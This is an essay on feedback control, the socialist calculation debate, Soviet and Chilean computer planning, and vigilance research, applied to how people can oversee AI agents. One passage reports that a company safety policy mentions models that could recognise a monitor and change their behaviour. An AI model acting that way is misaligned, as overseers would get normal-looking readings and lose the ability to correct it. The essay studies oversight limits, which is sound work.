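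People disagree about whether such a rule should count as a model. An operator could follow it from a card on the wall without knowing anything about the tank. If one response were best in every state, a regulator that always gave that response would count as a model too. The theorem also covers only the simplest of the best regulators. A more complicated one could do equally well by choosing at random between equally good responses. A defender can answer that the card records which differences between states matter, and that somebody had to understand the tank to write it. That is true, but it doesn't show that the person on duty must understand the tank.

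In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, a technical report on the records that AI agents leave behind, Janssen (2026) applies the theorem only to supervisors who sense, decide and can affect what happens next. This excludes auditors who only judge past events. The calculation about delay is a better argument that overseers need to understand the system, because an overseer whose readings are ten doubling times old needs a very accurate predictive model.

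### Slow loops around fast ones

The limits so far assume that the overseer makes each correction herself. In cascade control, a fast inner loop makes the corrections and a slower outer loop adjusts the inner loop's target. With cruise control, for example, the driver chooses a speed and the car adjusts its engine many times a second to hold it. Some fighter aircraft are unstable by design. If a deviation doubled every fifth of a second, the longest workable delay in correcting it would be 0.29 seconds. A pilot could not keep such an aircraft level by hand, so a computer steadies it while the pilot decides where to fly.

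Cascade control is consistent with the data-rate theorem because the required information still flows, but through the inner loop. If automatic controllers handle the plant's 100 deviations, the supervisor has to deal only with what they leave uncorrected, such as a temperature that rises slowly over several hours.

The inner loop has to be clearly faster than the outer one. Suppose the outer loop corrects an error y at rate K, and the inner loop needs a time T to carry out most of each new instruction. Together they obey

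T · y″ + y′ + K · y = 0

where y″ is the rate at which y′ changes. The solutions swing back and forth if KT is greater than 1/4 and settle smoothly otherwise. The outer loop's own time scale, 1/K, should therefore be at least four times T. If the supervisor changes the target faster than that, she is reacting to the inner loop's unfinished work, much like the car dealer who over-ordered. Any delay of her own calls for still more separation. So Wiener's different time scales can be an advantage, provided the faster controller is on the inside and the slower one only sets its targets.

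Besides being fast, the inner loop must be strong enough to hold its target. Cruise control can't keep a car at 100 kilometres an hour up a hill too steep for the engine. The loop's measurements must also be right. If the speed sensor reads ten percent low, the car will hold the wrong speed precisely and the dashboard won't show the error, so the driver needs a separate source, such as a satellite navigation device. If the inner loop fails altogether, the fast deviation returns, and the person outside is still too slow to correct it. The pilot of an unstable aircraft, for example, can't take over by hand, so the aircraft needs a second computer.

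### What carries over to people supervising AI

Wang and colleagues propose a cascade for AI agents to counter what they call goal drift. During a long task, an agent's record of its work fills up with intermediate results, and the original instruction gradually loses its influence. Their fast inner loop regularly repeats the instruction to the agent and makes it plan again when it strays. Their slow outer loop revises the goal or asks a human overseer when the inner loop's corrections keep failing. This design follows control theory in placing the person in the slow outer loop, but the paper argues for a research programme and doesn't test whether such an inner loop keeps an agent on its goal. It also gives a reason to doubt this, since language models tend to repeat an earlier plan without taking account of what their tools have just returned, which is feedback the inner loop needs.

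*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It lists four requirements: setting and resetting goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, requisite variety, and subsystems whose goals agree with the larger ones. On this view, people might keep control of what they care about, such as the food supply, without directly controlling every AI system involved. Humans in the outer loop are in this position. The paper also treats how often a person can intervene as part of that person's variety. This makes a useful checklist, but it is less precise than Ashby's count, which treats a late response and a missing one as different faults.

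Janssen uses Ashby's law to argue against auditing AI agents at a single point in time, because the agents continuously choose new courses of action and the audit responds only once. He calls this "an application, not an information-theoretic proof", which is fair. The formula requires the number of distinguishable states of a group of AI agents and of the people who supervise it, and nobody has counted either.

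Janssen's example from finance doesn't depend on such a count. One agent is allowed to read confidential documents about a deal, and another is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. A log shows that both did what they were allowed to do, but not whether information from the documents reached the traders. The overseer sees the same log whether it did or not, so she must respond the same way in both cases, and more entries of the same kind won't help. Janssen plans an experiment in which panels of experts judge identical cases from either a bare log or richer records, but he has not yet reported results.

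The conditions on delay carry over best where harm compounds at a measurable rate, as when a faulty program copies itself from one computer to the next. If the copies double every ten minutes, a person who needs half an hour to respond can't steer the process and has to rely on stopping it. Much of the harm an AI agent could do doesn't compound. When an agent is about to delete a database, for example, the overseer either prevents the deletion or comes too late, so a gate or a backup helps her more than a quicker reaction.

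All of these results assume that the deviation doesn't depend on whether someone is measuring it, and AI systems may also break that assumption. Water in a tank behaves the same whether or not the operator is looking at the gauge. Chin and colleagues report that Meta's 2026 safety policy mentions models that could recognise a monitor and adapt their behaviour to it. If a model did that, the overseer's readings could look normal because she was taking them, and neither a shorter delay nor a higher data rate would correct the error.

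## Markets and central plans as feedback systems

Control theory assumes that an overseer can measure whatever she wants to correct, but it is doubtful that anyone can do this in an economy. Millions of people change what they buy, make and charge every day, mostly in response to things only they can see. Economists have argued since 1920 about whether a central planner could learn enough about these changes to correct them. Their dispute was about socialism, but anyone who supervises many fast local decisions, whether by people or software, faces the same question.

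### Lange's price rule

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) recounts that Ludwig von Mises opened the dispute over central planning by arguing that without private ownership of factories and machines there would be no real market prices for them, so planners could not tell which uses were worthwhile. Later critics added that a planner would have to solve thousands of simultaneous equations, which nobody could do in practice.

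The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that planners could find the right prices by trial and error. A planning board would announce a price for each good, and the managers of state factories would decide how much to make at that price. The board would raise the price after a shortage and lower it after a surplus.

This rule is a feedback loop. The board measures the shortage, the set-point is a shortage of zero, and the gain is how far the board moves the price for each missing item. Suppose that at a price of p pounds people want 1,000 − 10p bicycles a month and factories make 10p − 200. The shortage is then 1,200 − 20p, which is zero at £60. The board doesn't know either formula. It starts at £40 and raises the price by 2 pence for each missing bicycle.

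| Month | Price | Wanted | Made | Shortage | Price change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £40.00 | 600 | 200 | 400 | +£8.00 |
| 2 | £48.00 | 520 | 280 | 240 | +£4.80 |
| 3 | £52.80 | 472 | 328 | 144 | +£2.88 |

The fourth price is £55.68, and each further round closes two-fifths of the remaining distance to £60. If the board instead moved the price by 11 pence per bicycle, the price would go from £40 to £84, then to £31.20, then to £94.56, missing £60 by more each time. In this example, any gain above 10 pence makes the swings grow.

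### A computer instead of a market

In a 1967 essay, Lange wrote that if he were answering his critics again, he would put the equations on a computer and have the solution in less than a second. He now described the market as an old-fashioned servomechanism, a device that uses feedback to correct its own errors. It was also slow, and its late corrections could oscillate or never settle. Pig farmers, for example, can overshoot much as the car dealer did, breeding too many animals when pork is expensive and too few when it is cheap.

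Lange also objected to trial and error in a real market because every price along the way, including the wrong ones, makes some people richer and others poorer. A computer can test wrong prices without anyone losing a job.

He still saw a use for markets. Computers had limited capacity, and he expected some economic problems to be too large for any of them. Socialist countries already sold most consumer goods through shops, so planners would have to check their computed forecasts against what people bought. He thought computers were most necessary for long-term investment, because current prices reflect current conditions and a large investment changes those conditions.

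Computing capacity limits central planning much less than it once did. Solving n linear equations by the standard method takes about ⅔n³ operations. At a million operations a second, a computer would need 11 minutes to solve the equations for a thousand goods and about 21,000 years for a million. The fastest supercomputers now perform more than 10¹⁸ operations a second, so they could solve the equations for a million goods in under a second. A real economy's equations are nonlinear and therefore harder to solve, but arithmetic is no longer the obvious obstacle it was when planners in the Soviet Union, and later in Chile, tried to run economies with computers.

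### What the centre cannot see

The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek had made a different objection in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that the data needed for a plan are "never for the whole society 'given' to a single mind". Much of the important knowledge concerns particular circumstances, such as an idle machine, a half-empty cargo ship, or surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supplies. The people nearby know these things, often only for a short time. Hayek thought statistics could not convey this knowledge to a central board, because statisticians have to lump together items that differ in location or quality, and those differences may determine what somebody should do.

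Suppose the bicycle factories have idle machines that the board doesn't know about, and can make 100 more bicycles a month at any price. The right price is now £55. A computer using the old formulas will still calculate £60, at which people want 400 bicycles and the factories make 500. A faster computer would only get the same wrong price sooner. Hayek's objection is about what the centre can find out, so faster computing doesn't answer it.

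Lange's older method handles the idle machines better. A board that follows the cautious rule sees 100 unsold bicycles and lowers the price by £2 without needing to know where they came from. Hayek admired market prices for the same reason. If tin becomes scarce, its users only need to see the higher price to use less of it, whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. Hayek compared these users to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials.

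But Hayek's argument also counts against the trial-and-error board. The board posts one price for bicycles, though children's bicycles may be scarce in one city while racing bicycles pile up in another. Ashby's law of requisite variety implies that a board with few prices can't tailor its response to each of thousands of local situations. It could set a price for every model in every city, but then it would have to measure shortages for each one. The board is also slow. When a supplier fails to deliver, a factory manager can call another the same morning, while a board that meets monthly may not notice for weeks. Hayek thought the economic problem was mainly one of adapting quickly to change, and concluded that decisions should be left to the "man on the spot".

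Hayek wrote that local knowledge "by its nature" cannot enter into statistics. His example of the half-empty ship is a poor one today, since a shipping company can track the free space on every vessel. How much local knowledge a centre can collect depends partly on its instruments.

### Whether a market regulates itself

Heylighen, in *The Economy as a Distributed, Learning Control System*, describes the market as a negative feedback loop in which demand is the goal and price adjusts the effort that goes into production. Lewis (2016), in *Purposeful behaviour, Expectations, and the Mirage of Social Justice*, reports that Hayek first applied the term "negative feedback" to markets in 1968. In Hayek's version, the error is the difference between what people expected and what they got. A baker who expected to sell 500 loaves and sold 400 will bake fewer the next day or charge less. Because the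 market works through disappointed expectations, Hayek argued, it could not also guarantee everyone the income they thought fair. He added the condition that only a few of the relevant facts should change at a time.

Scholars disagree about how much Hayek took from cybernetics. Oliva, in *The Road to Servomechanisms*, reports a widespread view that it greatly influenced his ideas about complexity. Lewis found only 12 references to cybernetics in Hayek's discussions of economic issues, and concludes that they restated an account of prices he had already worked out. Cybernetics had more influence on his psychology. In *The Sensory Order* (1952), he explained that when a person moves, the highest centres of the brain give the general direction and lower centres correct the deviations, which is a form of cascade control. Hayek's economy also has inner loops that correct deviations, but it has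 no highest centre to set a common goal.

In *Cybernetics* (1948), Norbert Wiener attacked the belief that free competition is homeostatic, meaning that it keeps itself steady the way a body maintains its temperature. He saw instead a world of booms and failures, revolutions, and wars that everybody loses. He compared the market to a game with many players, whose changing alliances make the outcome unstable. A Greek blog post that reproduces part of the passage, *Norbert Wiener κι ελεύθερη αγορά* (2010), concludes that each company regulates itself but the free market has no goal and no feedback.

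That conclusion is too strong. The baker and his competitors each have a goal and correct their errors, and together their corrections usually bring the supply of bread close to demand. But nobody has chosen a set-point for the economy as a whole, and some of its loops amplify deviations. When house prices rise, people may buy in the hope of further rises, which pushes prices up again. Lewis reports the economist Ulrich Witt's complaint that Hayek borrowed negative feedback from cybernetics and ignored positive feedback. Wiener's examples of dictatorships and wars are weak evidence about markets, but booms and busts support him. They don't show that a planning board would do better, since the bolder board in the bicycle example also produced a boom and bust.

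### A model in which AI favours the centre

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens Hayek's case because it can turn knowledge that one person held into data that a company can copy, and because it lets a central office process far more data at once. A shopkeeper may once have been the only person who knew that a customer loved peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's headquarters can now learn this from its tills.

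The model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in a chain. Each manager can put effort into learning what her neighbourhood likes, but no contract can specify that effort in advance. How hard she tries depends on how much of the resulting value she can claim in bargaining. The model takes a weighted average of three cases: all three parties work together (weight 1/3), she works with headquarters alone (1/6), and she works by herself (1/2).

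The comparison depends on two quantities. The coordination gain, λ, is how many times more her effort yields when headquarters directs both cafés. Her autonomy, α, is the fraction of the value she could realise without headquarters. The case where all three work together is the same whoever owns the cafés, so it drops out. If headquarters owns them, the other two cases contribute λ/6, since she can do nothing alone without a café. If she owns hers, they contribute 1/6 + α/2. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when

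λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters also has at least as much reason to invest when it owns the cafés. The first proposition is therefore that central ownership creates more value if the gain from coordination is large enough compared with what the managers could achieve alone. If a manager could achieve a fifth of the value alone, coordination would have to raise the productivity of her effort by more than 60%.

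The second proposition restores Hayek's conclusion. If only the manager can hold the local knowledge, her owning the café as well creates more value. Headquarters can't use the café without what she knows, so owning it doesn't strengthen headquarters' incentives, but taking it away from the manager weakens hers. AI changes the result by making the knowledge transferable. Headquarters can then own both the café and the knowledge, and the first proposition applies again.

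A further result covers throughput. If headquarters can process only K of N cafés, the required coordination gain rises to

λ > N/K × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Suppose there are 100 cafés with an autonomy of one fifth. If headquarters can handle only ten of them, central ownership pays if coordination makes effort about twelve times as productive. If it can handle all 100, a factor of 1.2 is enough. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership may also pay when they are not met.

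Some companies centralised decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s, a computer system at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies calculated when each shop should mix dough, bake, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder, said the shop manager's job was to carry out the plan. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers chose what each store would stock. These cases show that a centre can collect some of the knowledge Hayek thought was local, at least in a chain of similar shops. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that AI may still fail in rare situations with little data, and that a distant controller can be too slow when a response is needed within milliseconds.

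The model explains who should own and direct assets, but not whether anyone can catch the centre's mistakes. Suppose an AI system at headquarters directs all 100 cafés. Its capacity K has risen from ten to 100, but the executive who supervises it can still check only as many decisions as before.

### Knowledge that appears only in a choice

The economist Sinclair Davidson denies that AI solves Hayek's problem. He distinguishes information, which someone can record, from knowledge that comes into existence only when a person has to choose. He borrows an example from Lynne Kiesling, also an economist, who asks what a reader would pay for a can of sparkling water. Most people couldn't say until they were at an airport, choosing between a $1.99 can and a free drinking fountain. Before they choose, there is no answer for a planner to collect, however good the planner's instruments are.

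Davidson also argues that AI is only backward-looking, because it learns from past data. This argument is less convincing for a system connected to shop tills, which receives data on new choices within seconds and can test different prices. But such a system still learns by letting people choose, so it depends on something much like a market.

Davidson also accounts for the success of large companies, which he says can plan because outside markets supply them with prices and sales figures. General Motors tried to centralise its decisions in the 1920s, and a downturn in 1924 revealed that it had no reliable data on how many of its cars customers were buying. Its president, Alfred Sloan, set up a system of dealer reports and hired another firm to supply figures on new registrations. This supports Davidson on the need for outside information, but it also shows that central managers can sometimes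 fix gaps in their information once they notice them.

Kiesling and her co-authors Brennan McDavid and David Chassin argue that AI agents move the knowledge problem into the relation between a person and the agent acting for her. A family might let an agent buy its electricity, charge its car and adjust its heating. One morning the car is charged and the bill is low, but the bathroom is freezing. The agent followed its instructions, and the family has discovered a preference it hadn't thought to state. Someone could have prevented this by watching the agent all night, but that would remove most of the reason for having one. Telling one agent what a family wants is easier than learning what millions of people want, as Hayek's planner had to, though a family may know much less about electricity markets than a planning board would.

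Davidson doesn't expect machines to cheat as employees sometimes do, because machines have no interests of their own. He expects problems to come from unstated knowledge, changed conditions and programming errors. By contrast, *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) argues that designers can't specify a reward for every situation, just as employers can't write a contract for every situation, so nobody can be sure what an agent is optimising.

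Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, describes a hypothetical trading system trained during decades of falling interest rates. It may learn simply to hold long-term bonds, because that was always profitable. When rates rise, it keeps following this strategy competently, although the strategy is now wrong. Davidson could call this a change in conditions. Whatever it is called, the system's owner has to notice that the strategy it learned is no longer what she wants.

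### Replacing a plan and steering the result

The planning debate mixes the claim that automatic feedback can replace a plan with the claim that a centre can steer that feedback towards its own goal. These claims need different evidence. Lange believed both, while Hayek believed the first and wanted to "dispense with the need of conscious control".

A field test in the American electricity industry, described in Kiesling's *what transactive energy already knows* (2026), supports the first claim on a small scale. For a year, more than 100 households on the Olympic Peninsula took part in an automatic auction for electricity. Their devices submitted bids, and the resulting price determined which of them ran. If the devices bid for 600 kilowatts when the local line could carry 500, the price rose until enough of them stayed off. The limit varied between 500 and 1,500 kilowatts, and the auction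 kept demand within it without anyone drawing up a heating schedule. Households on real-time prices saved 27% on their bills and cut their peak demand by 15 to 17%. However, the test covered only one good in one place, and Kiesling has spent years developing such markets and advocates for them.

She contrasts the auction with a planned system, in which a utility calculates prices from past costs and forecasts and sends them out without first getting input from the devices. Lange's board falls between the two because it sets prices itself but changes them when it sees a shortage.

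The auction also bears on the second claim. The operator of such a market decides how much load to allow and can revise the rules. It needs to know only what the line can carry and how much the devices are drawing, not who wants a hot bath. A centre can therefore steer a process it could never plan in detail, provided it can measure and influence the quantity it cares about. The price wouldn't ensure that no pensioner sat in the cold, since it might keep the load within the limit by making the poorest households switch off their heating. For that, the operator would need temperature readings from homes and another means of intervening. The auction is also too slow to prevent damage that takes a second, because it is held only every few minutes.

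Central banks steer on a far larger scale, setting an interest rate and reading market prices to judge what traders expect. Brunnermeier warns that AI traders could learn how a central bank responds while the bank remained unable to interpret how they decide. Prices might then become harder to read, leaving the bank with worse information about a fast market. He presents this as an adverse scenario to prepare for, and thinks that AI's benefits to finance probably outweigh the risks. His proposals include simpler and more robust rules for central banks, and separating markets so that people can fall back on some that humans still run.

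## Attempts to run economies by computer feedback in the Soviet Union and Chile

Engineers in the Soviet Union and Chile tried to give economic planners up-to-date knowledge of what was happening in each factory, which Hayek thought planners could never have. Soviet engineers installed separate systems in factories but never built a national network, and Chile's Project Cybersyn ran in part for about eighteen months before a military coup ended it. Long before anyone could test whether computers were fast enough to run an economy, both projects had problems over who supplied the figures and who could act on them.

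### The Soviet plan for a national network

In 1959, Anatoly Kitov, a colonel and military engineer, proposed linking computers at large factories and government agencies into a single management system, as Ulaghchi's *A lost cyber utopia* (2020) recounts. The armed forces feared having to share information with civilian planners, according to P2P Foundation's *OGAS*, and the proposal failed. Kitov, who had also criticised the Defence Ministry too openly, lost his post and his party membership, as Gateway to Russia's *How the USSR tried to create its internet in the 1960s* reports.

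The mathematician Viktor Glushkov took up the idea in 1962. His plan, OGAS, had three tiers: a computer centre in Moscow, up to 200 centres in other major cities, and up to 20,000 terminals in factories and other important places. An account in P2P Foundation's *Cybersyn* gives only 30 to 50 centres for the middle tier. With 20,000 terminals, each centre would have served about 100 if there were 200 centres, or nearly 670 if there were 30. In the feedback loop described in Amusing Planet's *OGAS* (2026), terminals would continuously send economic data upwards, and planners would use it to adjust targets and move resources.

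Computers were scarce in the Soviet Union. The Digital Antiquarian cites a January 1970 census that found 5,500 working computers there and 62,500 in the United States. But one computer for each of Glushkov's 201 centres would have taken less than 4% of the Soviet total, so the shortage alone doesn't explain why nobody built the upper tiers.

*A Internyet comunista* (Santos Junior, 2024) reports that officials debated the plan until 1970 and rejected part of it. *How Not to Network a Nation*, by Benjamin Peters, examines the many attempts to build a national network between 1959 and 1989, all of which failed. Danny Yee's review of the book (2017) quotes Peters's view that institutions, politics and personal connections mattered far more than the technology. *InterNyet*, by the historian Slava Gerovitch (2008), follows the proposals through the same official debates. Gerovitch, quoted by Ulaghchi,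 says the reformers hoped to change the government with "a technological tool whose uses the government itself defined". A ministry that wanted to keep its figures private could therefore accept the computers without linking them to others.

Factory managers had their own reasons to resist. According to a declassified CIA report on Soviet factory computer systems, installing one disrupted work and put the production target at risk, and once it worked, it threatened the manager's ability to control and manipulate information. Suppose a factory can make 1,000 tractors a month, but its manager tells the planners 900. He gains from the false report because he gets a target of 900, which he can still meet if some parts arrive late. A terminal that reported how long each machine ran would reveal the spare capacity, and Moscow would raise the target.

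P2P Foundation reports that by the 1980s the project had broken up into unconnected, incompatible local factory systems. According to the CIA report, poor telecommunications and too little investment were also to blame, since data had to travel largely over telephone and telegraph lines. A factory could use its computer to correct its own production, but planners in Moscow still had no fast national feedback loop.

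### How Cybersyn was meant to work

Salvador Allende became president of Chile in 1970 and set out to build socialism by democratic means. By the end of 1971, his government had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 of the country's most important industries. Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development corporation, CORFO, asked the British management consultant Stafford Beer to help run them. The historian Eden Medina recounts in *Project Cybersyn* that Beer arrived in November 1971 and got time on only one mainframe computer. He planned to connect it to the factories with telex machines, which send typed messages over long distances. The previous government had bought 400 of them but never installed them.

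Beer based the design on his Viable System Model, a general plan for organisations that he drew from the human nervous system. *El proyecto Cybersyn* lists its five parts: one produces goods, one coordinates the producers, one allocates resources, one adapts to the outside world and one sets policy. According to *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (Medina, 2011), the first three handle daily work and pass up only the most important information, so the other two can focus on the future. Each factory contains the same five parts on a smaller scale.

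P2P Foundation quotes Medina's earlier research on how this was supposed to work in practice:

1. Once a day, each factory sends a few figures to Santiago by telex, such as its output, its raw materials and the number of absent workers.
2. Staff in Santiago copy the figures onto punched cards and feed them into the mainframe.
3. A program called Cyberstride compares each figure with the acceptable range for that factory and discards the normal ones.
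4. If a figure is unusual, the factory's state-appointed manager gets a warning and a set time in which to solve the problem as he sees fit.
5. If he doesn't solve it in time, the Cyberstride team alerts the next level of management.

Wikipedia's *Project Cybersyn* gives four levels: the firm, its branch of industry, the wider sector and the whole economy.

Cyberstride had to distinguish a bad day from the start of a lasting problem. It used Bayesian forecasting, which revises the probability of each explanation as new figures arrive. Suppose a cement works that normally makes 100 tonnes a day reports 80, and that one such drop in five is lasting. A lasting drop produces another low figure the next day with a probability of 0.9, and a passing one with a probability of 0.1. After a second low figure, the probability that the drop is lasting is

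(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 69%

A third low figure raises it to 95%. With one report a day, a planner who wants to be that sure has to wait two days after the first drop. If he acts sooner, he will respond to more false alarms.

The program could show that cement output had fallen, but not that a kiln had cracked. Beer accepted this limit, holding that people can regulate a very complex system by watching what its parts do, without knowing how each part works. Warning the factory first made sense because the people there could go and look at the kiln.

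### How much of it ran

The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his notebook *Project Cybersyn* (2022), uses Medina's book to assess the project's four parts.

| Part | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Telex network | Carry figures and messages | Worked, and the government used it |
| Cyberstride | Flag unusual figures | Ran, but its warnings came too late |
| CHECO, a simulator of the economy | Try out policies in advance | Produced some models, with no sign that decision-makers consulted them |
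| Operations room | Show the results to decision-makers | A prototype with hand-drawn slides |

P2P Foundation reproduces an estimate that the system covered between a quarter and half of the nationalised economy. Engineers had to study each enterprise before choosing which figures to collect and what range to accept. They also depended on factory managers who doubted the system was worth their time. *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* reports that Raúl Espejo, the project's director, had no authority to force factories to use the system.

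Delay made this worse. A review of Medina's book on the blog The Yorkshire Ranter says that factories were often behind with their data and received predictions of events that had already happened. A manager who gets Tuesday's warning on Friday has little reason to hurry with the next day's figures, and if he sends them later still, the next warning is even less useful. A faster mainframe would not have broken this cycle as long as the figures reached it late.

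### The strike of October 1972

In October 1972, thousands of truck owners began a national strike intended to halt the economy. Flores proposed a command centre in the presidential palace for about 35 people, including the president and his cabinet. He also set up separate centres for transport, industry, energy, banking, agriculture, health and the supply of goods. Telex machines, many already in place for Cybersyn, connected these centres to the palace. Beer estimated the traffic at 2,000 messages a day, more than one a minute.

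A factory running out of fuel could report this to the industrial centre, which passed the message to enterprises that could help. The government learned from other messages where it could find trucks and which roads were open. According to Wikipedia, Gustavo Silva, an energy official at CORFO, said the telex machines helped organise deliveries into the city with only about 200 trucks while 40,000 drivers were on strike.

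The telex network provided feedback, but people made all the decisions. Shalizi finds no sign that Cyberstride or the operations room played any part, and thinks telegrams would have worked as well. Silva valued the telex's written record because it let officials trace and correct their mistakes. Shalizi points out that the strike ended in a political compromise, in which Allende brought generals into his cabinet, though the network had probably bought the government time and a better bargaining position. Some accounts claim instead that the network defeated the strike.

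The network also shortened the delay in collecting Chile's economic statistics, which had previously taken six months. For a short time after the strike, clerks used its telex messages to compile a daily report for the palace on production, transport and shortages, with figures only a few days old. A shortage that doubles every month grows 64-fold in six months but only by about 12% in five days.

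In August 1973, the truck drivers struck again. The government could once more see which trucks were available and which roads were open, but it could not stop attacks on the vehicles that kept running. By the middle of the month, 20 people had died. Flores had already concluded that Cybersyn could not deal with the country's larger problems, such as runaway inflation and a lack of foreign credit. On 11 September, the coup ended Allende's government and the project.

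### Decentralised regulation or central control

Beer defined control as a system's ability to regulate itself, and he wanted factories to keep as much freedom as the stability of the whole economy allowed. *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* contrasts this with the Soviet approach, which collected large amounts of production data to improve state planning. Cybersyn sent limited information upwards and was meant to let factories manage themselves. *Spontaneity and Control* (Hancock, 2024) argues that Beer shared a philosophy of knowledge with Hayek, since both believed that complex systems organise themselves in ways nobody fully understands. The two men met at a conference in 1960, and Beer wrote in his diary that Hayek had found Beer's approach to managing companies a revelation.

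The best evidence for the opposite reading comes from the project's own telexes. When Cyberstride detected an unusual figure, an employee at the computer centre alerted the factory, CORFO's telex room and Espejo at the same time. The rule that gave the factory time to solve the problem alone was central to Beer's design, but the technology did not enforce it, so a senior official could have ignored the deadline and intervened at once.

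Workers also had less influence than Beer hoped. He said nobody was better qualified to model a factory than the people who worked in it, but engineers built the models. Their methods included timing the work, which managers elsewhere had used to gain more control over labour. Espejo warned Beer that if cybernetics ignored power, a government might use it for repression. Beer then received invitations from Brazil and South Africa, both under repressive governments, to build similar systems.

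Medina concludes that Cybersyn might have supported democracy and autonomy if the team had built it as Beer imagined, but that a different government could easily have got around the safeguards. The evidence supports both conclusions. Beer intended the system to decentralise control, but it would have made central control possible. Chile's economy in 1973 showed neither effect, because Cybersyn never regulated much of it.

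### Lessons from two unfinished projects

These projects do not show whether a computer could plan an economy. The Soviet network was never completed. In Chile, Cyberstride could warn of a problem, but managers and officials still had to find another supplier or a spare part, so it did not replace a market or a plan. Medina (2015), in *Rethinking algorithmic regulation*, acknowledges that nobody knows how Cybersyn would have worked in the long term.

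The cases are better evidence about what an overseer needs before computing speed matters, namely people who will supply accurate figures on time and others who will carry out corrections. Members of Allende's government disagreed about which problem had mattered most. Sergio Bitar, a former mining minister, said, using Ashby's term, that the government had disturbed the market's self-regulation without increasing its own "variety controls" quickly enough. Flores said that he had needed to persuade other people, and that variety had not been his problem. These explanations are compatible, because an order that nobody obeys does not add to the responses a government can actually make.

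Cybersyn's most lasting idea is escalation by exception, in which each level deals with its own problems and passes up only those it hasn't solved within a set time. Wang and colleagues' design for AI agents follows the same principle by referring problems to a human when automatic corrections keep failing.

The method saves attention by filtering the figures and by leaving the factories to deal with most of the flagged problems themselves. Suppose 400 factories each send ten figures a day and the filter flags one in a hundred. If the factories solve nine-tenths of the 40 flagged problems in time, four go to the next level.

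Giving each level time to solve a problem delays the warning to the levels above. If each of Cybersyn's three lower levels had two days, the top level would hear about a problem after six days. A shortage that doubled every three days would by then be four times as large. The time limits therefore have to match how fast a problem grows, and an urgent problem may need to go straight to the top. The filter also depends on honest figures. If the tractor factory's manager reports 900 tractors every month regardless of actual output, his figures will always look normal, and nobody above him will get a warning.

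## Experiments on people who monitor automated systems

Cybersyn's designers assumed that a manager who got a warning in time would notice it, understand it and act. Psychologists have tested such assumptions since the Second World War by putting people in front of machines that sometimes fail and counting what they miss. People are poor at watching for rare faults, and they take longer to understand a situation than to take the controls. They also tend to trust a machine that is usually right. It is less certain how much of this holds for trained professionals, since many participants were students.

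### Mackworth's clock

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth why its radar operators were missing German submarines. Mackworth devised a simplified version of the operators' job, in which participants watched a six-inch pointer move around a blank white dial one step per second. The pointer skipped a step twelve times in twenty minutes, and participants had to report each skip. Some participants watched for one or two hours, and others for two half-hours with a break between them, according to Shalev in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*.

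In the two-hour sessions, Mackworth's participants missed about 16% of the skips in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. After that their performance declined only slightly. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from a US National Research Council report, says that later experiments found the same pattern, called the vigilance decrement. The decline is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurs in the first 15 minutes.

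A half-hour break restored performance completely. A telephone call after an hour, urging the participant to try harder, also improved it sharply. Warning participants in advance about a dangerous period with more signals made no difference. Shalev concludes that people cannot keep up performance for long periods. That is fair if it means full performance, but Mackworth's participants were still catching more than 70% of the skips at the end.

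Psychologists still disagree about what declines as people keep monitoring. People may lose sensitivity, becoming worse at telling signals from the background, or they may see signals as well as before but become more reluctant to report doubtful ones. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of this dispute. In 1995, See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found a loss of sensitivity in most of them. Thomson and colleagues later objected that many such losses could be illusory, because monitors raise so few false alarms.

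For example, suppose a monitor catches 80% of signals and raises one false alarm per 1,000 ordinary events. If she only becomes more reluctant to report signals, and now catches 60%, the standard model predicts that her false alarms will fall to about one per 8,500 ordinary events. An experiment with 1,000 ordinary events can't reliably detect that fall, so her caution may be mistaken for a decline in her ability to see signals.

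A simpler possibility is that the monitor's attention lapses for a few seconds at a time. When researchers reanalysed one large data set with a method that allows for such lapses, the apparent loss of sensitivity disappeared. Klein and Feltmate think that several causes operate at once and that ruling out a loss of sensitivity altogether would be unwarranted. The cause matters to employers because breaks may help a monitor whose attention lapses, while one who has become too cautious may need to know that false alarms won't count against her.

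### Faults that almost never happen

Rare signals are harder to catch even in a short session. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If a reviewer checked 10,000 decisions of which 100 were wrong, a 30% miss rate would let 30 errors through instead of seven.

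*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to answer "absent", a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not change reliably. The true shift may be smaller, because the less precise studies reported the largest effects and more than half of the eligible results lacked the necessary data.

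Feedback after every answer made the shift larger, although Mackworth had found that telling people how they were doing reduced or even removed the vigilance decrement. The results probably differ because, when targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that no target was present, so people learn not to expect one.

Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, but those figures don't separate the effect of targets being rare from the effect of their being hard to see. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, however, found no increase in misses for rare targets even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

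### Taking back the wheel

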